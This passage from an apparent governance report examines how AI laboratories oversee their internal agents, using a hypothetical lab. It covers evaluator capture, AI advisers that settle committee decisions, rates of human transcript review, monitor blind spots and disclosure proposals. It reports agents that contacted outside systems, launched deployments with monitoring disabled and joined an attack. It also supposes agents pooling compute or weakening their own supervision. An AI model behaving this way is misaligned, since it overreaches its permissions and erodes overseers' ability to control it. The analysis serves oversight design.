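Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter, also at Harvard, worry about the reverse problem in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, whose abstract LexBlog reproduces. They argue that OpenAI and Anthropic let self-appointed guardians decide how much of the investors' profit to give up. The only earlier example they found was at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, where in their view the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If they are right, shielding a board from all outside pressure to prevent capture can also leave nobody able to correct its mistakes.

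### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator should be harder to capture than a safety team whose budget and careers depend on the laboratory. But outside evaluators still rely on laboratories for access, sometimes for money, and often for their next jobs.

Access matters most, because nobody can test an unreleased model without the developer's permission. Shayne Longpre and colleagues warned in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that even research on public models could be risky. Companies' terms of use discouraged it, and some researchers feared losing their accounts or facing legal action if they published their findings. Longpre and colleagues considered laboratories' own programmes for researchers a poor substitute, because the companies chose who took part.

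Some evaluators' results appear first in the laboratory's own publications. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes sections on alignment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, and by Apollo Research. The Institute has also published separately. Mint reports that it found GPT-6 Astra more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. Taxpayers fund the Institute, so it does not lose a client when it publishes an unwelcome finding, although OpenAI could still give it less access next time.

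Published criticism of this kind shows that evaluators are not simply mouthpieces. METR likewise criticised Anthropic's public account of its progress, though in a redacted report. But some bad news may also impress customers. For example, a finding that a model is dangerously good at hacking is also evidence that the model is powerful. A better sign of independence is a published finding that embarrasses the company and has no commercial value, such as evidence that a model deceives its users.

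The best evidence on what happens when companies choose and pay their own inspectors comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran the experiment and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Under the usual system, each plant hired its own auditor to measure its pollution. These auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but independent teams measured again and found that 59 per cent did. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other teams check some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80 per cent less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't, and the plants reduced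 their pollution.

An AI laboratory usually chooses its own evaluators, as the factories in Gujarat chose their auditors. METR refuses payment, which removes part of the problem, but free use of unreleased models is also valuable to an organisation that exists to study them. The remedy in Gujarat depended on a definite legal limit for each pollutant, so that an auditor's report could be plainly false, and on a second team being able to repeat the measurement at the same chimney. AI evaluation mostly lacks both. A second evaluator can repeat METR's work at Anthropic only if Anthropic gives it access.

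Jobs create a subtler kind of dependence. Kwak notes that 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists between 2009 and the middle of 2010. He argues that regulators and lobbyists were often the same people at different stages of their careers, so they trusted each other easily. AI evaluators and laboratory researchers have similar training and friends in common, and laboratories pay more.

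Universities might supply evaluators with fewer such ties, but many of their AI researchers leave for industry. In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that about 70 per cent of people completing AI doctorates took jobs in industry in 2020, compared with 21 per cent in 2004. The number of AI professors whom companies hired away each year had risen eightfold since 2006. Industry also had the equipment to build the largest AI models and produced 96 per cent of them in 2021, up from 11 per cent in 2010, so academics who wanted to study them increasingly needed a company's help.

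*The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), by Roman Jurowetzki and colleagues, followed researchers' careers and found that those with more influential papers, and those who worked on deep learning, the technique behind current models, were more likely to move to industry. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* that students from universities that lost AI professors between 2004 and 2018 went on to found fewer AI start-ups. When a professor leaves, future evaluators therefore lose some of the training they would have had.

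These studies count moves and measure their effects on research and teaching. None tested whether people who hope to work for a laboratory judge its models more leniently. Researchers could check this by giving evaluators the same test results under different laboratories' names, then comparing the verdicts of those who had recently applied for jobs at the named laboratory with those of evaluators who had not.

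## When AI advice settles an organisation's decisions

An honest safety committee at Calder could lose its real authority to an AI adviser, just as it could lose it to a head of testing whose summaries it never checks. The minutes would still record human decisions, and no rule would have changed. Whether this counts as capture depends on how far the advice determines the committee's decisions and whose interests it serves.

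### A model of who really decides

The distinction between formal and real authority comes from *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), by the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole. In their model, a principal has the right to choose a project, and an adviser makes proposals. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and at least one would be a disaster. The principal has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing.

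If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser says. If only the adviser is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The adviser's proposal therefore prevails with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the probability that the principal is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is.

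Say Calder's committee has time to study six proposals a week, and its AI adviser understands nine in ten.

| | 10 proposals a week | 120 proposals a week |
|---|---|---|
| Committee is informed and decides | 60% | 5% |
| Adviser's proposal prevails | 36% | 85.5% |
| Neither is informed, so nothing happens | 4% | 9.5% |

Only the number of proposals differs in the second column, perhaps because agents now write them. The adviser is just as good as in the first column, and the committee works just as hard.

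Better advice also gives the committee less reason to study proposals itself. Suppose that when the adviser gets his way, the committee receives on average 80 per cent of the value of its own best choice. If the adviser is informed 30 per cent of the time, an uninformed committee can expect 24 per cent of that value, so studying a proposal gains it the other 76 per cent. If the adviser is informed 90 per cent of the time, studying gains it only 28 per cent, and a busy committee will sensibly spend the time on something else.

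The most important assumption is that an uninformed principal approves the adviser's proposal. Aghion and Tirole reason that if she chose blindly she would risk picking the disastrous project, and that the adviser's aims overlap with hers enough to make his proposal better than doing nothing. A committee could instead refuse whatever it doesn't understand. It would then block 95 per cent of the proposals in the second column, and the adviser would settle none of them. Calder could follow that rule for a dozen launches a year, but hardly for 120 proposals a week.

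The model also assumes that the principal and the adviser learn separately, which may not be true at an AI laboratory. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents already summarise, filter and analyse the results of safety evaluations. A committee member who has read such a summary may feel informed, although everything she knows about the results came from the adviser.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

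People who hand work to an AI agent usually assume they still make the important choices (Anthropic, *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls*, 2026). *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested this assumption in a randomised trial.

A study recruited 61 analysts with experience in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and 11 chose to work without an agent, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Each analyst received data about a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an optional advice service for its members. They had to estimate whether the service raised productivity and recommend whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The cooperative's board wanted a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

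*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes an analysis that involved four choices, each between two defensible options. The analysts could measure crop yield per hectare or yield relative to operating costs. They could adjust for differences between farms at one point in time or compare how much the two groups of farms had changed. They also had to choose which farms the estimate should cover and how to weight the data.

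A coin flip decided which option each analyst's agent would favour on each choice and in the final recommendation. Nobody told the analysts this. The agent had to make the best honest case for its side without distorting the data, and concede if the evidence went against it. The experiment therefore compared analysts whose agents leaned in opposite directions. The 11 analysts who worked without an agent were volunteers, so they were not a proper control group.

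Analysts chose the option their agent favoured 86 per cent of the time on average, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* gives the figure for each choice.

| Choice | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% |
| Weighting of the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | 82% |
| Farms covered | 81% |

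Some analysts had taken a side before the agent argued for one. They switched sides 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6 per cent of the time when it agreed.

The agent had less direct influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the service, 54 per cent of analysts recommended that, compared with 36 per cent when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that the overall effect on recommendations was not statistically significant at the usual threshold in the main analysis (p = 0.069) but was in a simpler one (p = 0.037). By that stage the analysts had an estimate to compare with the board's target, but it depended on the four earlier choices. In an exploratory analysis, the agents' leanings alone predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, while always guessing the more common answer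 would have been right 61 per cent of the time. An adviser may therefore affect a decision mostly through technical steps that a board never sees.

When they explained their choices afterwards, 77 per cent of the analysts repeated their agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, though the agents had influenced these analysts about as much as the others. A Chinese account, 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), adds that experience, education and distrust of AI did not reliably protect analysts from this influence.

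People fail to notice influence from other sources too. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers showed estate agents and students property listings with altered prices. The altered prices swayed the agents as much as the students, but most of the agents, unlike the students, did not admit it.

The trial's 86 per cent agreement rate is close to the 85.5 per cent in Calder's table only by coincidence, although Pistillo and colleagues cite the economic model and the trial in successive sentences. The model's figure is the share of decisions an adviser settles because the principal knows nothing. The trial's analysts were experts with the data in front of them, and one who ignored the agent completely would still have agreed with it half the time. If agents settled 72 per cent of the choices and the other 28 per cent split evenly, agreement would be 86 per cent. Neither option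 was correct, so no analyst could be "informed" in the model's sense. The trial does not show whether uninformed principals ratify, but it does raise a different concern, that well-informed people can also defer.

The result may not carry over to a laboratory's own decisions. The trial covered one task, one profession and one model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the researchers made the agents' leanings stronger than usual to measure the effect. The analysts also had nothing at stake, because the cooperative whose money they were advising on was imaginary. A safety researcher who must defend her conclusion to hostile colleagues might argue back more.

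The agents may also have helped the analysts. Those who used one took a median of 65 minutes, compared with 90 for the volunteers who worked without one. Three of the 50 users made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 volunteers. But the volunteers were less experienced on average, which could explain both differences.

Agents also have leanings that nobody assigned. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) gave agents identical numbers with different descriptions of what they represented. In all three topics tested, agents were most likely to confirm a claim when it fitted the model's existing beliefs, and least likely when it contradicted them.

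This matters more when everyone uses the same model. Suppose Calder asks five teams to study one question separately, and each team adopts its agent's leaning 86 per cent of the time. If all five agents lean the same way, the teams will be unanimous 47 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent if they chose at random between two answers. Management would naturally treat five matching reports as strong confirmation, when they may mostly reflect one model's preference.

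### How much agent activity people review

People at the laboratories review very little of what internal agents do. Anthropic's share comes from a calculation by Pistillo and colleagues, since the company does not publish the total number of transcripts (the records of agents' work):

1. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week.
2. They flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, so there must be 50 to 100 million a week.
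3. People review about 50 of the flagged transcripts.
4. The share that people review is therefore between 0.00005 and 0.0001 per cent, or between one in two million and one in a million.

Pistillo and colleagues infer from OpenAI's March 2026 account of its monitoring that between 0.001 and 0.01 per cent of its internal coding sessions went to people for review. Their headline figure of "less than 0.01%" covers both companies.

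These numbers are not evidence that OpenAI is more careful, because OpenAI's figure covers coding sessions while Anthropic's covers only the internal platform its staff use most. The Anthropic calculation also combines numbers from two documents, and would be wrong if those numbers measure different things. Both figures leave out what ordinary engineers see when they work with an agent and read its code.

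A small share can still be enough if the monitors choose well. Suppose Calder's agents produce a million transcripts a week, ten of which contain something harmful.

| How Calder picks transcripts for people to read | Share people read | Harmful transcripts caught per week |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 at random | 1% | 0.1 on average |
| 50, chosen by a good monitor | 0.005% | 6 |
| 50, chosen by a monitor with the same blind spots as the agents | 0.005% | 0 |

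The last two rows have the same share of human review but opposite results. To tell them apart, Calder would need to measure what proportion of harmful transcripts the whole process catches, which it could do by planting flaws. No laboratory has published such a test of its human reviewers. Anthropic has acknowledged that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the human step or the preceding AI summaries, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for reviewers as future work.

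Reviewers also have to act in time. When an OpenAI agent in training contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, the monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person was looking at it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Pistillo and colleagues consider an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once. Reviewing them all at 50 a week would take almost two years, although any company would presumably bring in more staff.

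Even perfect monitoring would not stop advice from settling decisions, because the monitors look for harmful behaviour, and an agent that makes an honest case for one of two reasonable options has done nothing harmful. A monitor would have had no reason to flag the agents that swayed the 50 analysts.

### Interference with a laboratory's own decisions

In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic assessed the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation might tamper with the organisation's systems or decision-making in a way that made a later catastrophe more likely. It rated the risk as very low but not completely negligible. In April 2026, when Anthropic was using a much more capable model called Claude Mythos Preview, it still rated the risk as very low, but higher than for earlier models.

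The figure of 50 reviews a week comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. The report states that reviews almost always happen within a week of the agent's work, and within a few days when a model is new. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, summarises METR's response as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Because Anthropic had not thoroughly tested its human reviewers, a low rating has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as how its models behave in tests. Relying on those tests is a weakness, since standard tests missed the deliberately misaligned Hacker-Opus.

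A review of a Google DeepMind safety case describes how the same damage could happen without sabotage. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims, because it was not good enough at hiding what it did or understanding its own situation.

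*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports the findings of six outside reviewers who each spent about a day a week for three months on the safety case. They describe "precursor pathways", in which today's model weakens a company's safety systems and a later model causes harm as a result. A misaligned model might do this on purpose, but it could also happen through organisational drift, as staff come to rely on AI too much. Suppose Calder's engineers let an agent maintain the tests for dangerous behaviour, and stop reading them because the agent has always done it well. If the tests gradually become useless, even without sabotage, Calder's next model will face almost no scrutiny.

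DeepMind's argument doesn't cover this route, because a model doesn't need to be good at deception if nobody is checking. The reviewers identified their pathways by brainstorming and had little contact with DeepMind, so the pathways are evidence that drift is possible but not that it has begun. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the safety case to make any decisions or had written it as research.

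### Three kinds of adviser

Suppose Calder's AI adviser recommends cutting safety tests from six weeks to two. The committee agrees, though it can't judge the technical argument. The adviser may be right, mistaken, or serving someone else.

If the last four weeks of testing never find anything, the advice is right. The committee has given up real authority, but the advice furthers its purpose, so this is not capture. Calder does depend on the adviser, because without it the committee might need months to learn how to judge such proposals.

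Suppose the adviser learned from older models, whose faults showed up quickly, but the new model's faults take a month to appear. The recommendation is wrong, although nobody intended that. Experts do not reliably catch such errors. The Transmitter describes a study of 50 professionals who read mammograms with and without a computer aid. With the aid, the six most skilled readers became worse at spotting difficult cancers.

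Ordinary people seem easier to mislead. TecnoAndroid reports on five experiments, with 3,132 participants in all, in which AI gave deliberately wrong suggestions on hard questions. Participants could always answer "I don't know", but did so far less often when they saw a suggestion. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, and their confidence nearly doubled. Paying for right answers and penalising wrong ones barely helped.

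An accident of this kind can do enormous damage. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes after installing faulty software in August 2012, even though nobody was working against it.

An honest mistake in an AI's advice can turn into capture without any change in the advice. The adviser's mistake alone is not capture, because no party is steering Calder's committee. But Calder's managers gain from shorter tests, since products go on sale a month sooner. If they discover the error and keep quiet, they are steering the committee towards their own interests from then on, even though they never tampered with the adviser.

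In the remaining case, the AI's advice serves a hidden party. A manager might have had the AI trained to favour early launches, or a supplier might have provided a model biased towards the supplier's own chips. If the manager or supplier repeatedly gets their way through this advice, it is capture in the full sense.

Users may be quite happy with such an adviser. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people made everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker, with the help of an AI adviser. Some advisers had secret instructions to promote a worse option, which raised the odds of a participant preferring one roughly five- to eightfold. In the financial decisions, 97.5 per cent of participants called a neutral adviser helpful, compared with 87 per cent for the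 basic manipulative adviser and 79 per cent for a version that also used known persuasion techniques. A laboratory's committee should be harder to fool than consumers making small choices, but the experiment suggests that Calder would learn little by asking the committee whether it was satisfied with the adviser.

The hidden party could also be the misaligned model itself. Pistillo and colleagues suggest that such a model might approve safety experiments that waste money and time, which would slow safety work without any obvious misconduct. An organisation can therefore be captured by its own AI only if the AI has aims. If it has none, people can still depend on it too much or use it to capture one another, but the AI can't be the party that gains.

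A committee would have trouble telling the three advisers apart, because each gives a confident and well-argued recommendation. Records of past advice help somewhat. If two suppliers are equally good and the adviser prefers the same one in at least 17 of 20 purchases, the odds against this being luck are nearly 390 to one. Calder would know that its adviser favoured one supplier, but not why. The supplier may have tampered with the model, or the training data may have contained more articles about its chips.

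### Following good advice is not capture

One objection is that sensible people follow good advice. A patient who does what her doctor recommends has not lost her independence, and TecnoAndroid makes the same point about the 50 analysts. Every option their agents recommended was defensible, so an analyst who accepted a sound argument was arguably doing her job.

The economic model supports this reply up to a point. Suppose a perfect choice is worth 100 to Calder's committee, and its adviser is informed nine times in ten. Studying 60 per cent of the proposals subtracts 20 from the committee's payoff, and studying 5 per cent subtracts 1.

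| What the adviser's choice is worth to the committee | Result if it studies 60% | Result if it studies 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 72.4 | 81.0 |
| 30 | 50.8 | 29.7 |

The committee does better by checking very little when its adviser wants nearly the same things as it does. If the adviser's aims are quite different, checking so little loses the committee over 40 per cent of what it could have had. Checking very little stops being the better policy when the adviser's choices are worth about 73.

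The reply therefore works only if the committee knows the advice is good. Calder's committee has to find this out for itself, without the medical licences, second opinions and other patients' experience that a patient can rely on. The adviser may also change every few months as the laboratory trains new models. If the committee checks nothing, it could move from the top row to the bottom row without noticing.

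The committee can catch an adviser that is often wrong by checking a small random sample of proposals. Suppose the adviser gets one proposal in ten wrong. If the committee picks six proposals a week at random and studies them without the adviser's help, it has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one bad recommendation within four weeks. Random checks are much less useful against an adviser that is wrong once in 1,000 proposals and saves its bad advice for the occasion that matters. Six checks a week would have only about a 27 per cent chance of catching that adviser in a year. The committee should therefore study every launch and every change to its own safety tests, and check a sample of the rest.

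Mediafax reports that Herdağdelen and colleagues also suggest having agents present the case for both options and ask for the expert's opinion before giving their own. Asking first may reveal deference more than prevent it, since analysts who had already taken a side still switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed. A written record of first opinions would show a committee how often its members changed their minds, and in which direction.

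### When an organisation needs fewer people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues more broadly that people could lose influence even if no AI system plots against them. Economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they cannot run without people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, the institutions can keep working well while responding less and less to what people want. Each replacement makes sense to whoever decides on it, and anyone who holds back falls behind competitors.

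The paper is about whole societies, but its argument also applies to a single laboratory. Suppose Calder replaces the 20 analysts who prepare papers for its committee with agents that write better papers at a tenth of the cost. The analysts also knew which results worried the testers and would mention them to committee members over lunch, though this was in no job description. Calder loses this without anyone deciding to give it up. A year later, agents also choose which questions reach the committee. Its members can still reject anything, but everything they know about the company now comes from the systems they are supposed to oversee.

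Pistillo and colleagues expect a similar loss once agents set research priorities, because staff may no longer understand which goals the research serves. They quote Anthropic's warning that its teams may already accept code changes "they don't fully understand".

A laboratory should be easier to correct than society as a whole because it has outsiders who can step in, as long as they don't rely on the same models for their own view of what is happening. If Calder goes wrong, its shareholders can replace the board, a court can order it to stop and customers can leave. AI could also strengthen a committee. If a second, independent model helped Calder's committee to understand half of its 120 proposals instead of one in twenty, the first adviser would settle 45 per cent of all the proposals instead of 85.5 per cent.

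Kulveit and colleagues describe a tendency but do not measure how far it has gone in any one organisation. Evidence from laboratories suggests it had not reached their main decisions by 2026. *rTaste* (2026), a study of how well AI agents judge research ideas, cites a METR assessment of four frontier laboratories that found no evidence that any of them relied on agents to set research agendas or budgets. *rTaste* also found that a team of agents proposed no better experiments, on average, than a single agent using the same model, so running more agents may not be enough to replace a person's judgement.

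AI agents are taking on more research decisions. In one recent Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment, and people contributed meaningfully only by setting the direction. That may be a good division of labour if people choose the direction from their own knowledge of the field. But if they choose from options the agents wrote, the agents have already settled much of that decision too.

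## What companies and lawmakers have done or proposed

A laboratory can list consequential decisions that it commits to leave to people, however capable its AI systems become. Pistillo and colleagues call these non-delegable decisions. Their candidates include approving an expensive training run, deploying a model within the company, retiring a model and relaxing the monitoring of agents.

### Decisions reserved for people

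No laboratory is known to have published such a list. Senior staff and committees still make these decisions, but a company can change that practice without telling anyone. Anthropic has come closest to a commitment. It filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026 and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). Pistillo and colleagues report that in the amended version, Anthropic said it was considering requiring "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but it has not said which decisions. The same filing warned that Anthropic might soon reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", a threshold in its own safety policy, so it might need the rule soon.

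A list can fail because of what it leaves out. Epoch AI's catalogue of research tasks includes choosing the next experiment and committing a lot of computing capacity to a project, but not relaxing the monitoring of agents. A laboratory that copied its list from the catalogue would leave agents free to reduce their own supervision. Spending limits can leave gaps too. If Calder's committee had to approve any training run that costs more than $2 million, an agent could spend $9 million on six $1.5 million runs without asking anyone, so the limit has to apply to the whole project.

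Agents may also cross a limit that everyone understands. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled. A written rule would probably not have stopped them, so Calder would also have to deny agents' accounts permission to switch off monitors. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose every case in which an agent makes a reserved decision anyway. These disclosures would omit any cases the company doesn't notice, which are more likely when an agent has switched off its monitor.

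### Three lines of defence

Reserving a decision for people achieves little if their bonuses depend on reaching a particular answer. Many banks try to separate the staff who take risks from the staff who check them, under a model called the three lines of defence. Jonas Schuett, who studies AI governance, applied it to AI companies in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2022). At Calder, the researchers and product teams would form the first line, because they create the risks and are mainly responsible for managing them. Safety and compliance specialists, the second line, would set rules for those teams and challenge their decisions. Internal auditors, the third line, would check whether both groups do what they claim, and would report to the board.

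Schuett argued separately for the auditors in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). He said they could find safety practices that don't work and give directors a more accurate picture of the risks, though he accepted that this might not be enough. The proposal targets both capture and ignorance. At OpenAI, for example, auditors could have told the directors within months whether the Superalignment team was getting the chips it had been promised. The directors could still have broken the promise, but they couldn't have claimed ignorance.

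Banks' experience with the three lines of defence model is discouraging. A British parliamentary commission concluded in 2013, after several banking scandals, that the model had promoted a "wholly misplaced sense of security". Staff who brought in revenue had more status than those who checked them, and it had become unclear who was responsible for what.

Calder's three groups may also miss the same dangerous flaws if they all rely on the same AI model to read the evidence. If each group misses one flaw in five, only 8 in 1,000 get past all three when the groups miss them independently, but up to 200 in 1,000 could when they share a model. Calder's auditors would therefore need a different model, or enough time to read some of the evidence themselves.

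Six companies accepted a version of this arrangement on 29 September 2026, when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Accord is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026) notes in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. According to the extracts in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company promised four things:

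1. Controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment", and keep them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives all the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The Accord covers internal deployment, at least in general terms, because a model in training has no customers yet. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. The companies will meet to write the standards themselves. Until they do, a company could keep its promise by choosing an auditor it likes and a test it expects to pass.

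A board committee may also be less independent than it sounds. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, any director on such a committee would owe the seat to Elon Musk. The signatories did accept that it "may make sense" to make these steps law later.

### Practising without the main model

A laboratory cannot learn from any of these checks whether it could keep operating if it had to withdraw its main model. Calder could find out by working without the model for a planned week, but no laboratory is known to do this.

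Other businesses hold similar rehearsals. *Weathering the Unexpected* (Kripa Krishnan, 2012) describes how Google deliberately causes failures in its own systems for several days each year to check that it could keep working after a disaster. Google, which owns Google DeepMind, therefore has long experience of such exercises, but it has not reported one in which researchers lost their AI agents.

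A rehearsal can fail if people know the date. Calder's teams would finish their urgent work the week before, and the test would show little disruption. To prevent this, managers could choose a random week in each half-year and give only a day's notice. Managers may also weaken the test by exempting systems that seem too important to interrupt, since those are the systems they most need to test.

Calder's monitors are AI models too, so if they run on the model that Calder withdraws, nothing will monitor the remaining agents. Calder would have to stop those agents as well or monitor them with something else, and it would be better to discover this in a rehearsal than after finding that the model was dangerous.

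A second model held in reserve would make a withdrawal less disruptive. European law already requires something similar of banks. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, a financial company must have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports an important function. No comparable rule applies to a laboratory's own model, and no laboratory is known to keep another developer's model ready to take over its research. (Spreading chip orders among suppliers, as Anthropic does, protects a laboratory only against losing chips.)

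Calder could send the reserve model 5 per cent of ordinary tasks, so that the model keeps working as engineers change the surrounding tools. If Calder used an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, it could run the model on its own chips without sharing secrets with a competitor. Such a model would probably be less capable than a competitor's best model, but nobody could cut off Calder's access to it.

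### What Apollo would have laboratories disclose

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research propose that laboratories report how much of their research they have delegated and whether people can still check it. They want the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a US government body, to turn their measures into a standard. The table lists the main measures and how each could mislead.

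| What Calder would report | Problem it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss | Review that doesn't work | People and models may be more careful when they suspect a test |
| Time from an agent's action to the repair | Reviewers who can't keep up | Letting agents handle warnings shortens the time |
| Automation level for each type of task | Research that runs without people | Calder rates its own work |
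| Computing capacity that agents may allocate | Agents that can pursue their own projects | Agents can pool small allowances |
| Share of planted bad proposals that people override | Rubber-stamping | People who reject everything score 100 per cent |

Planting flaws to test whether checks catch them is an old idea. American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays, and medical laboratories must analyse samples whose contents the regulator already knows. The method is useful because it tests the whole process. Suppose Calder plants 100 flaws in its agents' work. The monitors flag 90, automated filters pass 60 of those to people, and people recognise 45. Calder could truthfully say that its monitors catch 90 per cent of flaws, even though the whole process misses 55 per cent.

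Apollo has already run this kind of test on automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could gain work from a rule that required more such tests. This is a reason to let several organisations do the testing.

The time to review and repair is the sum of three delays: from the agent's action to the monitor's warning, from the warning to a person's review, and from the review to the repair. When an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot in September 2026, almost 90 per cent of the time OpenAI took to stop the run came after a person had started looking. A faster monitor would have made hardly any difference, but someone with the authority to stop the run at once might have shortened the delay.

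Pistillo and colleagues also want governments to treat a sudden increase in this time as an alarm. Their example is an incident that sets off 5,000 flags, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 reviews a week, even if the reviewers worked on nothing else. If ordinary flags kept using up those 50 reviews, the backlog would never be cleared. To clear it in two weeks, the company would have to review 2,500 flags a week, fifty times the usual number.

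In the example, the extra 5,000 flags would create a two-year backlog only if people had to review all of them. They would add only 5 per cent to Anthropic's total for a normal week, and automated filters keep nearly all flags from reaching people. Staff could end up reviewing them all if they stopped trusting the filters, as they might if they suspected that the model that caused the incident also ran the filters. A useful disclosure would therefore include how many flags people could review in an emergency, as well as how many they review now.

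Reporting automation levels by task would fill a gap in Anthropic's figures, which give only overall shares. Suppose Calder has ten research projects with ten tasks each, and agents lead 26 of the 100 tasks. They might lead two or three tasks in every project, with people doing the rest. Or they might lead every task in two projects and six in a third, so two projects would already run with very little human work. The overall share is 26 per cent in both cases. OpenAI reports how often agents succeed at each type of task but not how independently they work, so readers can't tell the two cases apart from its figures either.

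Independent agents can do more if they also control computing capacity. A limit on each agent isn't enough if agents can work together. If Calder lets each agent spend $200 a day on experiments without approval, a thousand cooperating agents can spend $200,000 a day. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, so cooperation on that scale is possible.

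The test with planted proposals is the hardest to run. It would show whether the people who approve reserved decisions use their own judgement, but a laboratory makes few such decisions. If Calder's committee considers twelve real launches a year, managers could perhaps add three false ones before members became suspicious. A committee that catches only 37 per cent of bad proposals would still catch all three one time in twenty, so Calder would have to combine several years of results or run the test mostly on smaller decisions. It should also report how often the committee rejects good proposals, so that refusing everything doesn't count as success.

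### Other ways to measure automation

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Alan Chan and colleagues propose ways to measure how far AI research and development has been automated, and how this affects the pace of AI progress and people's ability to oversee it. Their measures include how researchers spend their time, how research spending is split between computing and staff, and incidents in which AI systems subvert the work.

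Such measures would reveal a gradual change that Apollo's tests could miss. If the time Calder's researchers spend checking agents' work rises from 20 to 60 per cent, checking has become the bottleneck, and managers will be tempted to automate it. Spending is harder to interpret, since computing's share can rise simply because chips become more expensive. Neither figure would show whether the researchers catch flaws when checking.

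The research organisation RAND's October 2026 paper, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, focuses more on how closely people should supervise a particular agent. As Pistillo and colleagues describe it, RAND treats an agent's autonomy as one factor in how much oversight it needs. An agent that makes programs run faster on chips can do less damage than one that also designs its successor's tests. Calder could use RAND's approach to plan how much supervision to provide, and Apollo's tests to check whether that supervision works. It could use Chan and colleagues' measures to detect whether the amount of work was outgrowing its staff.

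### Evaluators who work inside the laboratory

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a laboratory for weeks or months, with access to staff and unreleased models. The arrangement is meant to overcome the secrecy of internal deployment and give the public a judgement from someone the laboratory doesn't employ. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to it in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. The arrangement remains voluntary. California's governor also showed interest in it in an executive order he signed on 18 September.

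METR's stay at Anthropic is the best test of the idea so far. It corrected the company's public account in a way no outsider could have, but the redactions and the dropped check weakened the result. A laboratory could prevent this by agreeing in advance not to narrow the evaluators' task and to show a second group everything it redacts.

Evaluators who spend a year alongside a laboratory's researchers may start to see its problems as the researchers do. Evaluators already depend on laboratories for access and often for future jobs, so replacing each team after six months would help, even though the new team would have to learn the laboratory's systems from the beginning.

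### What the laws cover

Most AI law concerns products, and a model that only a lab's employees use isn't a product in the ordinary sense. The table shows the status of the main measures in late November 2026.

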